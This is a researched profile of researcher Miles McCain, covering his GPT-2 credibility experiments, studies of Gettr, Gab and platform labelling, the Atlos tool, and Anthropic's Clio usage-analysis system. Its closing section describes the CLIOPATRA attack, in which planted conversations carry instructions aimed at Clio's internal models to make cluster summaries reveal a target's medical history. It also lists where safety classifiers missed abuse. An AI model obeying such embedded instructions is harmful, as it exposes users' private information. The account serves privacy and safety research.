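# Miles McCain: From the Stanford Internet Observatory to Anthropic's Societal Impacts Team

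## Career, collaborators and present role

Miles McCain, who signs some publications R. Miles McCain, is a research engineer who studies how people use and abuse online services. As an undergraduate, he worked at the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied the abuse of online platforms. He then joined the societal impacts team at Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models. The team is a small group that studies how AI affects people and society. His best-known work is Clio, short for "Claude insights and observations", a system that sorts very large numbers of Claude conversations into groups of similar ones and summarizes each group. Researchers can use it to see how people generally use Claude without reading any individual's conversations.

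Most of the evidence on how people use AI is held by the companies that sell it. Anthropic conceded in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) that researchers outside the labs have two poor options: the analyses that labs choose to publish, which often answer the labs' own questions, and public collections of conversations, which lean towards casual use. Much of the societal impacts team's published work relies on Clio, which the company renamed Anthropic Insights in August 2026. In the spring of that year, Anthropic also let three outside research groups use it for their own studies. What McCain and his colleagues built into the system or left out therefore affects what the public can learn about how people use Claude.

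### Stanford, Apple and CISA

According to the *Stanford University* page of his personal website, McCain was an undergraduate there from September 2020 to June 2024. He majored in Symbolic Systems, which combines computer science with the study of mind and language, and designed his own concentration, "Digital Safety, Security, and Society". He won a Sterling Award, given to the top 25 graduating seniors in his school, and left one class short of a master's degree in computer science. In high school he had founded Politiwatch, a nonprofit that uses technology to promote political accountability and digital rights, and in 2019 he had worked on software for local newsrooms and on cyber policy for a US presidential campaign.

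McCain worked at the Observatory for almost all of his time at the university. In *Stanford Internet Observatory*, he describes himself as a technical research assistant there from October 2020, working on infrastructure, research projects and investigations; he left in June 2024. The Observatory's researchers studied misuse of the internet, from false claims about elections to the circulation of child sexual abuse images. They collected posts and account data from social networks, looked for patterns and published their findings. McCain was on the technical team that built the tools for this work, and he also worked with the Election Integrity Partnership, a coalition of research groups that tracked misleading claims about voting.

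Trust and safety is the industry's name for the work of finding and limiting abuse on an online service. A company's trust and safety staff write rules about what users may do, build software that detects violations, and block content or close accounts. The detection software, usually a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories), works best on kinds of abuse that somebody has already thought of. Researchers outside the company can see only what the service makes public and cannot remove anything. McCain has worked both as an outside researcher and inside a company.

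He also worked on open-source investigation, which establishes facts from publicly available material such as posted videos, photographs and satellite images. An investigator might work out where somebody filmed an air strike by matching the skyline in the video to a satellite image. The Brown Institute's *Miles McCain*, a profile from his student days, introduces him as the builder of Atlos, a platform where investigators collaborate on this work.

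He also held two shorter jobs during these years. In the summer of 2022 he worked on Apple's privacy engineering team. From December 2022 to March 2023 he worked on election security at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US federal agency that helps protect computer networks and critical infrastructure, including voting systems. These two lines of work are in tension, because finding abuse requires looking at what people are doing, which leaves them less privacy. The same tension arises in Clio.

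McCain also helped teach CS 106S, a one-unit course on programming for social good that supplements Stanford's introductory programming course. He lists his time on its teaching staff as January 2020 to June 2024, but the start date is presumably a mistake, since it falls eight months before he enrolled. His Lawfare contributor biography also lists a non-resident undergraduate fellowship at the Cornell Tech Policy Lab. He and a friend built and sold Paxo, an app that used AI to turn recordings of meetings into notes. They also built Watchpost, a tool that businesses could use to check the quality of their generative AI systems' output.

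### When he joined Anthropic

None of these profiles gives a date for when McCain started at Anthropic. His Stanford posts ended in June 2024, so he probably started that summer at the earliest, although he could have begun part-time before he graduated. There is firmer evidence that he had started by 12 December 2024, when Anthropic announced Clio. In the contribution statement of the paper *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), McCain has one of the largest shares of the work. On the day of the announcement, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) published a weblog note, also titled *Clio*, that listed McCain among the four team members who discussed the system in a 47-minute video interview.

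He must have arrived some time before that, since Tamkin and colleagues credit him with building the version of Clio that the paper describes and running most of its experiments. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) reports that the company used the system in late September to find a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines. McCain may not have been there yet, since an earlier prototype existed. But Hayden Field's profile of the team for The Verge, *It’s their job to keep AI from destroying everything* (2025), names him and his colleague Alex Tamkin as the people who looked for such misuse with the company's safeguards staff. The best estimate is that he arrived between the summer and early autumn of 2024.

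### The team and his collaborators

The team McCain joined began with one person, Deep Ganguli. In May 2020, Ganguli was research director at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI when he read OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, then its latest language model, and decided he had to get involved. His friend Jack Clark, who had left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, recruited him to work on how AI affects people. By Field's count, the team had grown to nine people by December 2025, when the company had more than 2,000.

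Most AI companies employ people to prevent direct harms, such as the use of their models for scams or biological weapons. Ganguli's team has a wider brief, which has included elections, discrimination, persuasion and the labour market. Field found no direct equivalent at Anthropic's main competitors. Ganguli describes the job as finding "inconvenient truths" that AI companies have an incentive to keep quiet, and sharing them with the public and Anthropic's leadership.

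Before Claude launched in March 2023, the Societal Impacts team could only test models and guess how people would behave with them. Thousands and later millions of people then began using Claude, but the team could not tell what they were using it for. It developed Clio to find out, which required someone who could build systems for processing large amounts of data, as McCain had done at the Observatory. Anthropic's job advertisement *Research Engineer / Scientist, Societal Impacts* describes this kind of job as designing and building the infrastructure for the team's research, with results that feed into publications, policy work, safety systems and products.

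Field writes that McCain "built the Clio tool", which is fair as shorthand but slightly overstates his role. According to the contribution statement by Tamkin and colleagues, Tamkin proposed the idea, led the project, built the first proof of concept with Ganguli, and led the experimental design and the writing. McCain built the system that could run at scale, led the discussions with civil society organisations to get their views on privacy, and made "deep" contributions to the experimental design, analysis and writing. Tamkin had been at Anthropic since the team had three members, but by the time Field's profile appeared he had moved to the company's alignment team, which works on understanding the models and making them safer.

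Esin Durmus was Ganguli's first hire, in February 2023, a month before the launch of Claude. Her first paper there examined whose opinions a chatbot reflects and whether they fairly represent people around the world. She later worked on a study of the value judgements that Claude makes. For Clio, she designed and ran the first versions of the multilingual tests. These mattered because a tool that summarises English well and other languages badly would give a false picture of who uses Claude and for what.

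Kunal Handa was a graduate student studying how babies learn concepts when he noticed that Tamkin was asking similar questions about computers, and wrote to him unprompted. Handa ran the Clio experiments on what people most commonly use Claude for, and contributed to those on safety and languages. By late 2025 he was studying the economic impact of AI and how students use it.

Saffron Huang came to the team through a joint project. She had co-founded the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that tries to give the public a say in how societies govern new technologies. She had also worked at DeepMind and the UK AI Safety Institute, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Saffron Huang*. In 2023 her organisation and Anthropic asked about 1,000 randomly chosen Americans to deliberate on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic compared the results with its own list of principles for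 Claude and made some changes. Huang was considering graduate school when Ganguli persuaded her to join him instead, in 2024.

### His reasons for working inside a company

McCain has said little in public about why he joined Anthropic, but he has explained why he stays. "I am not an academic flight risk", he told Field, saying that Ganguli's pitch was so compelling that he had never really considered a university career. Ganguli described the pitch to Field by recounting what he had told Handa and Huang when both had graduate school offers from MIT. He asked them what they wanted to achieve in a doctorate. They described things his team was already doing, and he pointed out that at Anthropic they could do them with engineers, designers and product managers, whereas in academia they would mostly work alone. Ganguli also values access to usage data that he could not study anywhere else. This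 access may be the strongest part of the case for someone with McCain's interests, since as a student he had to build his own tools to collect data from platforms.

Handa and Huang worried that they would have less freedom at Anthropic than at a university to publish findings that make AI companies look bad. Ganguli replied that in his experience Anthropic allowed this. The Clio paper, which McCain worked on, reported kinds of misuse that the company's existing safety systems had missed. McCain told Field he was "pretty surprised" at how open the team could be about such failings. He added that Clio became an important part of Anthropic's safety monitoring after the paper came out.

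When McCain said the team has an "open culture", he was describing its relations with the rest of the company. His example was the work on elections in late 2024. The societal impacts team built the infrastructure for testing how people might misuse Claude in an election and ran the analyses at intervals, and the safety team used the results to decide what to work on first. The two groups sit a couple of rows of desks apart and share a Slack channel where McCain and his colleagues can raise concerns. This is an employee's account, given to a reporter who could not see the team's workspace and was accompanied by public relations staff throughout her visit. It is good evidence of how the teams divide their work, but weaker evidence of what would happen if a finding seriously embarrassed the company, which has to approve what the team publishes.

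### The Anthropic Institute and his present role

A few months later, on 11 March 2026 according to eWeek's *Anthropic Launches Institute to Examine AI’s Impact on Jobs, Security, and Society*, the company set up the Anthropic Institute, a research arm under Jack Clark, who took the new title of Head of Public Benefit. Anthropic said the Institute would bring together and expand three existing teams: Societal Impacts, Economic Research and the Frontier Red Team, which tests the limits of what AI systems can do. Field had described Anthropic's index of Claude's economic uses as a product of the societal impacts team, so by this point a separate team was responsible for at least some of that work.

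Anthropic has also changed its description of the team. On its *Research* web page in early March 2026, it described a technical group that explored how AI is used in the real world, working closely with the policy and safeguards teams. Anthropic now puts the effects on people first, saying that the team measures how Claude changes the way people think, work and relate to one another, interviews users directly, and uses its findings to change the models and products.

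Some of this was under way before the Institute existed, though the reorganisation may have helped it along. In December 2025 Ganguli was planning to add surveys and interviews to the analysis of conversations, and most of the team wanted Anthropic to use their research more in its own products. McCain told Field that the research would have to reach people who never use an AI system themselves but are affected by it, in "concentric circles outward".

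Societal Impacts has kept its name and still publishes under it, most recently on 2 December 2026 with Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), a study of about 2,000 Claude users. The latest dated description of McCain's post is from December 2025, when Field called him a research engineer on the team and said he worked on the use of Claude for emotional support and companionship, and on limiting sycophancy, the tendency of a model to flatter its users or agree with them too readily. He probably moved into the Institute with his colleagues in March 2026. Anthropic's announcement does not confirm this, because the only researchers it named were three new recruits, and the company's current description of the team lists no staff.

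## Experiments, platform data and investigation tools before Anthropic

McCain was studying AI-generated text a year before he enrolled at Stanford. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but published only the smallest of its four versions because it worried that people would use the larger ones to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released those in stages over the next nine months, and meanwhile gave some outside researchers access to study the risks. McCain and Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, were among these researchers, and wanted to know whether readers would believe GPT-2's news stories.

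### The GPT-2 experiments

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) is OpenAI's report on the staged release. McCain is eleventh of its fifteen authors, who are listed in descending order of contribution. The third is Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic. McCain and Kreps signed an appendix on the credibility of GPT-2's stories, and McCain's GitHub account hosts the two programs they used for it. One removed advertisements and other extraneous text from the model's output, and the other showed each survey respondent a different story. McCain gave his affiliation as Politiwatch, his own nonprofit.

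The collaboration with Kreps grew into three experiments, which Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020) published in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science* as *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*. Miles Brundage worked at OpenAI.

For the first experiment, the researchers gave three sizes of GPT-2 the opening of a New York Times story about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship and had each model write the rest. They then randomly assigned readers to the original or to one of the machine-written versions. Readers found text from the smallest model, with 355 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), credible about 66% of the time. For the models with 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters, the figure was around 75%, which was not statistically different from the figure for the original article. Random assignment makes this a fair comparison of the texts people read,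 but according to Solaiman and colleagues, the researchers had generated 20 articles with each model and kept only the three or four most readable. The result therefore shows what a propagandist willing to sort through drafts could have got from GPT-2, more than how credible its ordinary output was.

Another experiment removed the human editor. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each model, McCain's program cleaned them up automatically, and 200 people per model, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, each read one. They rated how believable, accurate and clear the story was, each from 1 to 4, and the researchers converted the sum to a score between 1 and 10. The appendix to the OpenAI report gives mean scores of 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91, from the smallest model to the largest. The largest model's score is equivalent to an average of almost exactly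 3 out of 4 per question, which is rather good for text that nobody had checked. The difference between the two larger models was not statistically significant, though 19 of the largest model's 200 readers gave full marks on all three questions, compared with 14 for the middle model.

Some of the difference between these averages may come from who was on Mechanical Turk at each stage, because Kreps and McCain surveyed readers for one model at a time, starting with the smallest. The averages are also limited because all 900 stories began with the same sentence about a ship.

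In written comments, one reader noticed that the story had the United States and North Korea fighting two nuclear wars. Others let errors pass because the story seemed broadly plausible, or judged it by their politics. One wrote, "Sounds like something Trump would let happen". Several suspected fake news, but none suggested that the author was not human. In the journal article, Kreps and colleagues concluded that people are "largely incapable" of telling AI-generated text from human text. That conclusion is slightly stronger than credibility ratings can support, because a reader may find a story clumsy and still assume that a person wrote it, or suspect that a machine wrote it and still find it believable.

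The remaining experiment tested persuasion. It used immigration stories from the Huffington Post, Fox News and the Associated Press, and each reader saw the original, a GPT-2 version, or a GPT-2 version with a disclaimer that AI had produced it, giving nine conditions. In a summary for other political scientists, Kreps, McCain and Brundage reported that partisans found the original story that suited their side most credible, even though the outlets were not named. The disclaimer made Republicans more doubtful of the Huffington Post story but did not change Democrats' view of the Fox News story, which they already distrusted. No version measurably changed readers' attitudes to immigration. This is good evidence that one article seldom changes minds on a subject people already have opinions about. It cannot rule out an effect from months of exposure, or from messages tailored to a particular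 group, which the researchers suggested testing next.

OpenAI had a stake in the results. It supplied early access to GPT-2 under a non-disclosure agreement and employed a co-author of the journal article, although Kreps paid for the work from her own research funds. In the appendix, Kreps and McCain argued that the largest model was not significantly more open to misuse than the one OpenAI had already released, which suited OpenAI because it was about to release the largest one too. But with 200 readers per model, the study could easily have missed a real difference, and Kreps and McCain expected the gap to become statistically significant with more respondents.

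The credibility figures are now mainly of historical interest because GPT-2's stories became incoherent, which rarely happens with later models over the length of a news article. The distinction between believing a text and changing one's mind because of it remains more relevant.

### Gettr, Gab and Fizz

At the Stanford Internet Observatory, McCain turned to studying existing social media posts. On 1 July 2021 Jason Miller, a former spokesman for Donald Trump, launched Gettr, a social network modelled on Twitter. The Observatory opened a public code repository for its tool GoGettr the next day, according to the record for *GoGettr* (2021). McCain says he built the tool by reverse-engineering how Gettr delivered its data, and that he made similar tools for the far-right networks Gab and Dissenter.

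GoGettr needed no login because it requested data from parts of Gettr's servers that were open to anyone. According to the package's description, *GoGettr*, it could download posts and comments, trending posts and hashtags, the accounts that Gettr recommended to its users, and any user's profile, followers and followed accounts. Researchers can use this data to map who follows whom and see which subjects become popular, but it doesn't include private messages or the company's internal decisions. A separate team used the tool to collect 6.8 million posts and more than 18 million follower relationships for *"Gettr-ing" Deep Insights from the Social Network Gettr* (2022).

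Six weeks after the launch, McCain and his Observatory colleague David Thiel published *Topologies and Tribulations of Gettr* (2021), an analysis of the network's first month. They found that Gettr reached 1.5 million users only in August, after an early burst of growth had faded, and not in mid-July as Miller had claimed. In its summary of the report, the Observatory described a population much like that of Parler, an earlier alternative to Twitter: far-right users in the United States and Brazil whom larger sites had removed, along with a sizeable group of Arabic speakers.

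The more serious findings concerned moderation. Thiel and McCain ran images through SafeSearch, a Google service that estimates whether a picture is violent or sexual. Newshub (2021) reported that it flagged 0.9% of posts and 1.8% of comments that contained media. They also used PhotoDNA, which reduces an image to a digital fingerprint and compares it with those of known child abuse images. VICE reported 16 matches in the sample they checked. The true number could be higher, because PhotoDNA recognises only images already on its list. The matches alone would not prove that Gettr had no scanning system, since a poor one might have missed them. To test this more directly, the researchers uploaded several harmless pictures that PhotoDNA keeps on its list for testing, and Gettr accepted them.

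The following year, Thiel and McCain (2022) found in *Gabufacturing Dissent* that new users and money revived the struggling network Gab after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Twitter and Facebook had just suspended prominent right-wing accounts, and Parler had gone offline. In the Stanford Internet Observatory's *New report analyzes dynamics on alt-platform Gab*, the researchers suggested that these removals may have brought Gab millions of dollars and perhaps kept it solvent. The timing fits, but the attack itself also stirred up Gab's potential audience, and activity data cannot separate the two influences. If the researchers are right, a company that measures the success of a ban only on its own platform will miss some of the harm the ban does elsewhere.

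In November 2021 McCain and two fellow students, Aditya Saligrama and Cooper de Nicola, examined Fizz, an anonymous social app popular at Stanford. They told Joyce Chen (2022), who wrote about the case in the *Stanford Daily*, that anyone could query the app's database, identify the author of any post, and edit posts or make themselves a moderator. They reported the flaws to Fizz on 8 November. Two weeks later the company's lawyers sent them a letter that threatened criminal, civil and disciplinary action unless they kept quiet, and mentioned up to 20 years in prison. The students refused to keep quiet, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, represented them for free. In a statement to its users, Fizz acknowledged the main flaws and thanked the researchers but did not mention the letter.

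### Labels before the 2020 election

An outsider who finds a misleading post without a warning label usually cannot tell whether a moderator approved it or never saw it. McCain's work with the Election Integrity Partnership offered a way around this problem. Between September and November 2020, 97 people took turns searching social media for misleading claims about the US election. They logged examples in a shared tracking system and reported them to the platforms, whose staff confirmed receipt. Bradshaw, Grossman and McCain (2023) used these records in *An investigation of social media labeling decisions preceding the 2020 U.S. election*, so they could be confident that Facebook or Twitter had seen every post in their data.

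They discarded posts that were no longer online, because it was often unclear whether the user or the platform had removed them. Then they kept only claims with at least five surviving posts on one platform, and dropped those too vague to count as a single claim. This left 78 claims and 1,035 posts. In June 2021 a program took a screenshot of each post and checked it for a label, and at least one author reviewed the result by eye. The program was wrong 3.5% of the time.

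They counted a platform as consistent on a claim if it had labelled every post making that claim, or none of them.

| | Facebook | Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| Posts in the sample | 432 | 603 |
| Claims labelled consistently | 69% | 70% |
| Claims with mixed labelling | 11 | 14 |
| Mixed claims with no visible pattern | 10 | 8 |

This test counted a claim as inconsistently labelled if the platform treated even one post about it differently from the rest. Facebook labelled 54 of 55 posts claiming that Wisconsin had counted more votes than it had registered voters, and Twitter labelled just one of 136 tweets about a postal worker's allegation that a postmaster had backdated ballots. Both counted as inconsistent, while a platform that ignored every post about a claim counted as perfectly consistent. The figure of roughly 30% for mixed labelling is therefore the share of claims on which the platform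 made at least one exception, not an error rate.

Some of the exceptions had an explanation that did not appear in the companies' rules. Twitter almost always labelled tweets that used the word "SharpieGate" for the false story that officials had made voters use felt-tip pens to spoil their ballots. It did not label tweets that told the same story without the word. When Senator Thom Tillis claimed victory before anyone had called his race, Twitter labelled his tweet but not four tweets from unverified users that said the same thing. Across the whole sample, Bradshaw and colleagues found Twitter 22% more likely to label tweets from verified accounts. They found no such difference on Facebook, and no effect of language, links, images or video on either platform.

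Where the researchers saw no pattern, they called the decisions arbitrary, which means only that nothing visible to the public explained them. A moderator may have known about an account's past behaviour, or two moderators working separately may have disagreed. The findings cover only posts that stayed up, so they don't show how often the companies removed content. Within those limits, the researchers could answer a question that they couldn't have answered from public posts alone, because they knew what the platforms had reviewed.

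The reporting arrangement that made the study possible also drew the Observatory into a political fight. In November 2023 Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee published a staff report accusing the Partnership of helping the federal government censor Americans' political speech. Stanford and the researchers replied that they had studied public posts and reported their findings to the companies, which made their own decisions. The labelling data are consistent with that reply, since Twitter left 135 of those 136 tweets about the postmaster unlabelled. But the data don't settle the argument, because the study excluded posts that the platforms had taken down and its authors had been part of the Partnership. By June 2024 the Observatory's founding director and its research manager were both gone, and the election work had ended. Press reports described an institution being dismantled.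 Stanford denied dismantling it under outside pressure and said that the Observatory's founding grants were running out.

### Atlos

In the spring of 2022, a few months into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, McCain began working on the problem of checking whether a particular video is genuine. People were posting footage of the war faster than investigators could check it, and many of those investigators tracked their work in Google Sheets. He and others built Atlos to replace the spreadsheets.

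In a hypothetical case, someone in Kharkiv posts a phone video of smoke pouring from an apartment block, with a caption blaming a missile strike that morning. A volunteer adds the link to Atlos as a new incident, and the platform automatically saves a copy in case the owner deletes the post or the social network removes it. Another volunteer compares the roofline and a water tower in the background with satellite images to work out where the camera stood. To check the date, the investigators search for earlier copies of the video and compare the shadows and weather with the time in the caption. A more experienced colleague then reviews the reasoning before anyone relies on it. If the team used a spreadsheet, the video, notes and discussion could easily end up in different places. Atlos describes its platform as both a database and a collaborative tool, so the team can keep them together.

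If these steps succeed, the investigators have strong evidence that a strike hit that building on that day, but they may still not know who fired or why. They also cannot count attacks reliably by adding up such cases, because the database omits strikes that nobody filmed, and people film more in cities with working phone networks than in villages at the front.

The work is also hard on researchers, who may watch hours of footage of the dead and injured. Atlos says it applies the industry's standard safety measures by default. Such measures typically include warning people about graphic material and hiding it until they choose to look.

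The platform's best-known user was Bellingcat, an investigative group specialising in open-source methods, which used it to document harm to civilians in Ukraine. McCain's *Atlos* quotes the Bellingcat investigator Giancarlo Fiorella calling it a "game changer", and names National Geographic, the Brown Institute and Microsoft as supporters. Microsoft paid for cloud computing and carried out a security audit. The Brown Institute's *Atlos*, a project description probably from mid-2023, reports 105 users and well over 2,000 incidents, of which users had edited 253 in the previous two weeks. These numbers are modest for a website but respectable for a specialist tool about a year old. They measure activity, not whether investigators reached sounder conclusions than they would have with a spreadsheet.

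Atlos was a nonprofit and published its code under an open-source licence, so it needed another way to cover its costs. Its developers planned to sell subscriptions, with the help of a Brown Institute grant, and looked into whether a larger organisation might take it over. It is unclear what came of either plan. McCain's website, which carries a 2025 copyright notice, gives no end date for his work on Atlos, but this doesn't show that he was still working on it, because the site also gives no end date for his job at the Observatory, which he left in 2024.

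## How Clio summarises conversations

By 2024 Anthropic held millions of conversations that could have shown what people did with Claude, but it had good reasons not to read them. People tell Claude about their illnesses and their employers' plans. Tamkin and colleagues also worried that reviewers would have to read repetitive and sometimes distressing material, and could never keep up with the millions of messages that arrived each day. Companies also had a competitive reason not to publish usage figures, which reveal to rivals who their customers are.

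A company that knows what abuse it is looking for can search for it without reading everything. According to Axios' *Anthropic's new weapon to detect abuse* (2024), trust and safety teams typically use tools that flag particular keywords or try to predict malicious uses. Anthropic calls this approach "top-down". Clio works from the bottom up. It groups similar conversations, and an analyst looks through the groups for anything unexpected. An analyst browsing the writing category might notice a large cluster of formulaic text for search engines, wonder why so many people want it, and pass it to the safety staff.

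The Clio paper has 21 authors, and its first page lists only Alex Tamkin and McCain as equal contributors. In the acknowledgments, Tamkin and colleagues thank David Thiel and Shelby Grossman, McCain's co-authors on the Gettr and labelling studies, for comments and discussion.

### From a conversation to a cluster

Suppose Ines Harrow owns the only bakery in a village of 400 people. She tells Claude that her landlord, whom she names, wants to raise the rent by a third, and asks for help with a letter objecting to the increase. After six exchanges, she has a letter she likes.

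Clio begins by extracting "facets", or attributes, from the conversation. Ordinary code can extract some facets, such as the number of exchanges, but others need a language model. In 2024 Clio used Claude 3 Haiku, a small, cheap model. Clio instructs the model to answer a question about the conversation, such as what the user wanted overall, in no more than two sentences and without names, places or other identifying details. For Harrow, the model might write that the user wanted a letter objecting to a rent increase on a small shop. If the model follows its instructions, the summary omits her name, the landlord's name and the village.

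A separate model turns this sentence into an embedding, a long list of numbers that serve as coordinates for its meaning. Sentences with similar meanings get nearby coordinates even if they share few words. The k-means algorithm then sorts all the sentences into k groups. It starts with k provisional centres, assigns each sentence to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the groups settle. In mathematical terms, it tries to minimise

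Σⱼ Σ_{x ∈ Cⱼ} ‖x − μⱼ‖²,

where x is the embedding of one sentence, Cⱼ is a cluster and μⱼ is the average of its members. The analyst chooses k, which can run to many thousands. Every conversation ends up in exactly one cluster, however badly it fits, and the boundaries are partly arbitrary. Tamkin and colleagues accepted this because topics of conversation shade into one another anyway. Harrow's request might join 130 others about rent, repairs and deposits.

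Clio then drops every cluster that has too few conversations or too few separate accounts, so one talkative user's conversations aren't enough to keep a cluster. If only Harrow and two friends had asked about rent, analysts would not have seen a separate cluster for the topic.

For each remaining cluster, a larger model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024) reads a sample of the short summaries, and some from neighbouring clusters for contrast. It writes a two-sentence description and a title of at most ten words, again leaving out private details. Harrow's cluster might be titled "Write letters to landlords about rent and repairs". Claude then rates each description for privacy on a scale from 1 to 5, and Clio removes those that could identify a person, a small group or a particular organisation. For example, a description that mentioned the only bakery in a named village should be removed.

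Finally, Claude arranges the clusters in a hierarchy. A typical run might have 1,000 clusters at the bottom, 100 broader ones above them and ten at the top. Harrow's cluster sits under formal letters, which sits under writing. Analysts can browse the hierarchy as a tree or as a map, and colour the map by another facet, such as the language or how often Claude refused. They see Harrow's conversation only as one more in a total.

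Tamkin and colleagues estimated that running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, including $45 for the first step, in which a model reads every conversation. That is about a twentieth of a cent per conversation, so Anthropic could afford to run Clio whenever somebody had a new question.

### Accuracy

To measure how often Clio gets a topic right, the researchers tested it on invented conversations whose topics they already knew. They chose 20 broad topics and had a version of Claude divide them into narrower ones and write conversations about each. This produced 19,476 conversations, spread evenly across 15 languages. Clio summarised and clustered them without seeing the topics, then received the list of 20 and matched each cluster to one of them. It placed 94% of the conversations correctly, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy was highest for English, at 95%, and lowest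 for Georgian, at just under 93%.

Accuracy fell to 84% on a second set of 19,488 invented conversations about 18 harmful or unethical topics. Some of these topics overlapped, such as fringe conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health advice. Claude was also evasive about such material, both when writing the test conversations and when summarising them. Since Anthropic uses Clio partly to find abuse, the lower figure matters at least as much as the higher one. Both figures are probably higher than Clio's accuracy on real conversations, because a model wrote each test conversation to fit a topic, while real users change topics.

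The researchers therefore also checked real data by hand. They read 200 conversations, half of them flagged by Anthropic's safety systems, and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. The inaccurate summaries usually left out some of the user's requests in a long conversation. If Harrow had gone on to ask about sourdough, for example, the summary might have omitted that request. The researchers separately checked 5,904 cluster assignments and found that about 3% of the conversations did not clearly belong in their cluster.

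All these tests concerned what a conversation was about. In its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), Anthropic warned researchers not to cite the accuracy figures for clusters that describe users' emotions or Claude's behaviour, because the original paper did not validate them. It added that if Claude has to name a problem in every conversation, it will find one, however minor. The instructions for naming clusters make this worse because they favour titles that describe harm clearly, so ordinary legal guidance can be labelled "uncredentialed legal advice". Two runs on the same data also produce different clusters, so a small difference in size between two clusters means very little.

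### What people used Claude for in 2024

The paper's main survey used a random sample of one million Claude.ai conversations from people on the free and Pro plans. Web and mobile app development was the largest category, at just over 10% of conversations. Teaching and learning made up more than 7%, and business strategy and operations nearly 6%. There were also thousands of small clusters, including dream interpretation, crossword hints and counting the r's in "strawberry", a question people used to ask to catch language models out.

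Topics also varied by language. Conversations in Japanese and Chinese were more likely than those in other languages to concern ageing populations and care for the elderly, though elder care may still have been an uncommon subject in both.

For comparison, the researchers ran Clio on two public collections of chatbot conversations. In WildChat, which researchers compiled by offering free access to OpenAI's models, a large share of users wanted prompts for the image generator Midjourney. The other, LMSYS-Chat-1M, contained many attempts to test a model's limits. Coding was common in both collections and on Claude.ai, but the public collections otherwise gave a distorted picture of how people used Claude. The Claude.ai figures cover only one company's consumers in 2024, excluding all business customers, and are a poor guide to use today.

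### Spam, false alarms and missed abuse

The spam network that Anthropic found in late September 2024 is the clearest case of Clio detecting something the company's classifiers had missed. Many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Many legitimate businesses want keywords, so no single request broke the rules, and a classifier that judges one conversation at a time found no violation. Clio grouped the requests into one large cluster. Staff then investigated the accounts, concluded that they were coordinated, and removed them.

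Clio also found a group of accounts using the same elaborate prompt to draw Claude into sexual role-play, and several that were reselling access to Claude. Some of the abusers had varied their wording enough to evade a search for matching text, but Clio still detected them because it compares meanings. Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic used Clio to look for political misuse it had not foreseen. Most of what it removed was rather mundane use of Claude to write campaign material, which Anthropic's rules forbid.

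This work requires a different version of Clio from the one that processed Harrow's conversation. For safety investigations, Anthropic keeps the small clusters, skips the final privacy check and lets a small number of authorised staff trace results back to individual accounts. These staff can read conversations that the company has flagged. According to Anthropic's customer help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, the automatic anonymising applies when the company uses Clio for research or to analyse how people use its products. The promise that analysts see only groups therefore applies to research, not to safety investigations, where staff must identify an account before they can close it.

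The team also used Clio to test the classifiers themselves. Claude gave each conversation in a random sample a score from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was, and the researchers compared the average score for each cluster with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two generally agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. The disagreements were more useful:

| | What the comparison found |
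|---|---|
| False alarms | Job seekers' CVs, programming questions related to security, combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons |
| Often missed | Translations of sexually explicit text |
| Partly missed | An "uncensored novel" cluster, with 60% of conversations flagged |
| Mostly missed | An "unconstrained" role-play cluster, with 31% flagged |

The CVs probably set off the classifiers because they are full of personal information, which also appears when somebody is tracking a victim. These findings depend on Claude's scores being correct, which is reasonable to assume but not certain. People also scored 200 of the conversations, and their scores had a correlation of 0.84 with Claude's. When the classifiers missed a conversation, the user didn't necessarily get what they wanted, because Claude may have refused.

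McCain told Field he was surprised by the team's openness, understandably, since companies don't usually publish how often their filters miss a particular kind of pornography. His team hoped that other companies would use the findings to look for the same weaknesses in their own systems. But Tamkin and colleagues described the kinds of abuse in some detail without saying how many accounts were involved or how often Claude complied, so readers can learn where the filters were weak but not how much harm got past them.

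### The privacy claims

To test Clio's privacy protections, the researchers had a model rate data from 5,000 real conversations at successive stages, on a scale from 1 to 5. A rating of 1 means the text could identify an individual, and 2 means it could identify a specific small group or organisation. About 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2, which fell to about 1.5% after the first summary. Nearly all the final cluster descriptions scored 5, and none scored below 4. The team also tested the rating model on 1,237 examples, about half of which contained invented private details, and it classified 98% correctly.

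These results show that Clio rarely reveals private information by accident. They don't guarantee that it never will, or that it will withstand deliberate attempts to extract it. In *Research highlight*, a post on a privacy research blog, Ted recalled being "mildly surprised" that Anthropic had not used any provable form of protection. Ted had said nothing at the time because the layers of safeguards sounded reasonable and nobody had demonstrated a real risk.

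In March 2026, three researchers from University College London, the University of California, Riverside, and Google demonstrated an attack on Clio. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes an attacker who knows a little about a person and wants to learn more, such as what disease they have had. The attacker opens several Claude accounts and plants conversations that resemble the one the target probably had. They also contain instructions aimed at the models inside Clio. If the attack works, Clio puts the planted conversations and the target's in the same cluster, and the model that describes the cluster includes the target's medical history.

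The researchers attacked a copy of Clio that they built from the published description, not Anthropic's own deployment. They ran it on 1,000 conversations from WildChat, added invented medical conversations for 100 imaginary patients, and targeted the patients one at a time. The attacker knew the patient's age, sex and one symptom, had a list of possible diseases, and could experiment with the models Clio used. The researchers also assumed the attacker knew the minimum cluster size, which they set at 50. As a baseline, they had a model guess each disease from the same facts without seeing Clio's output.

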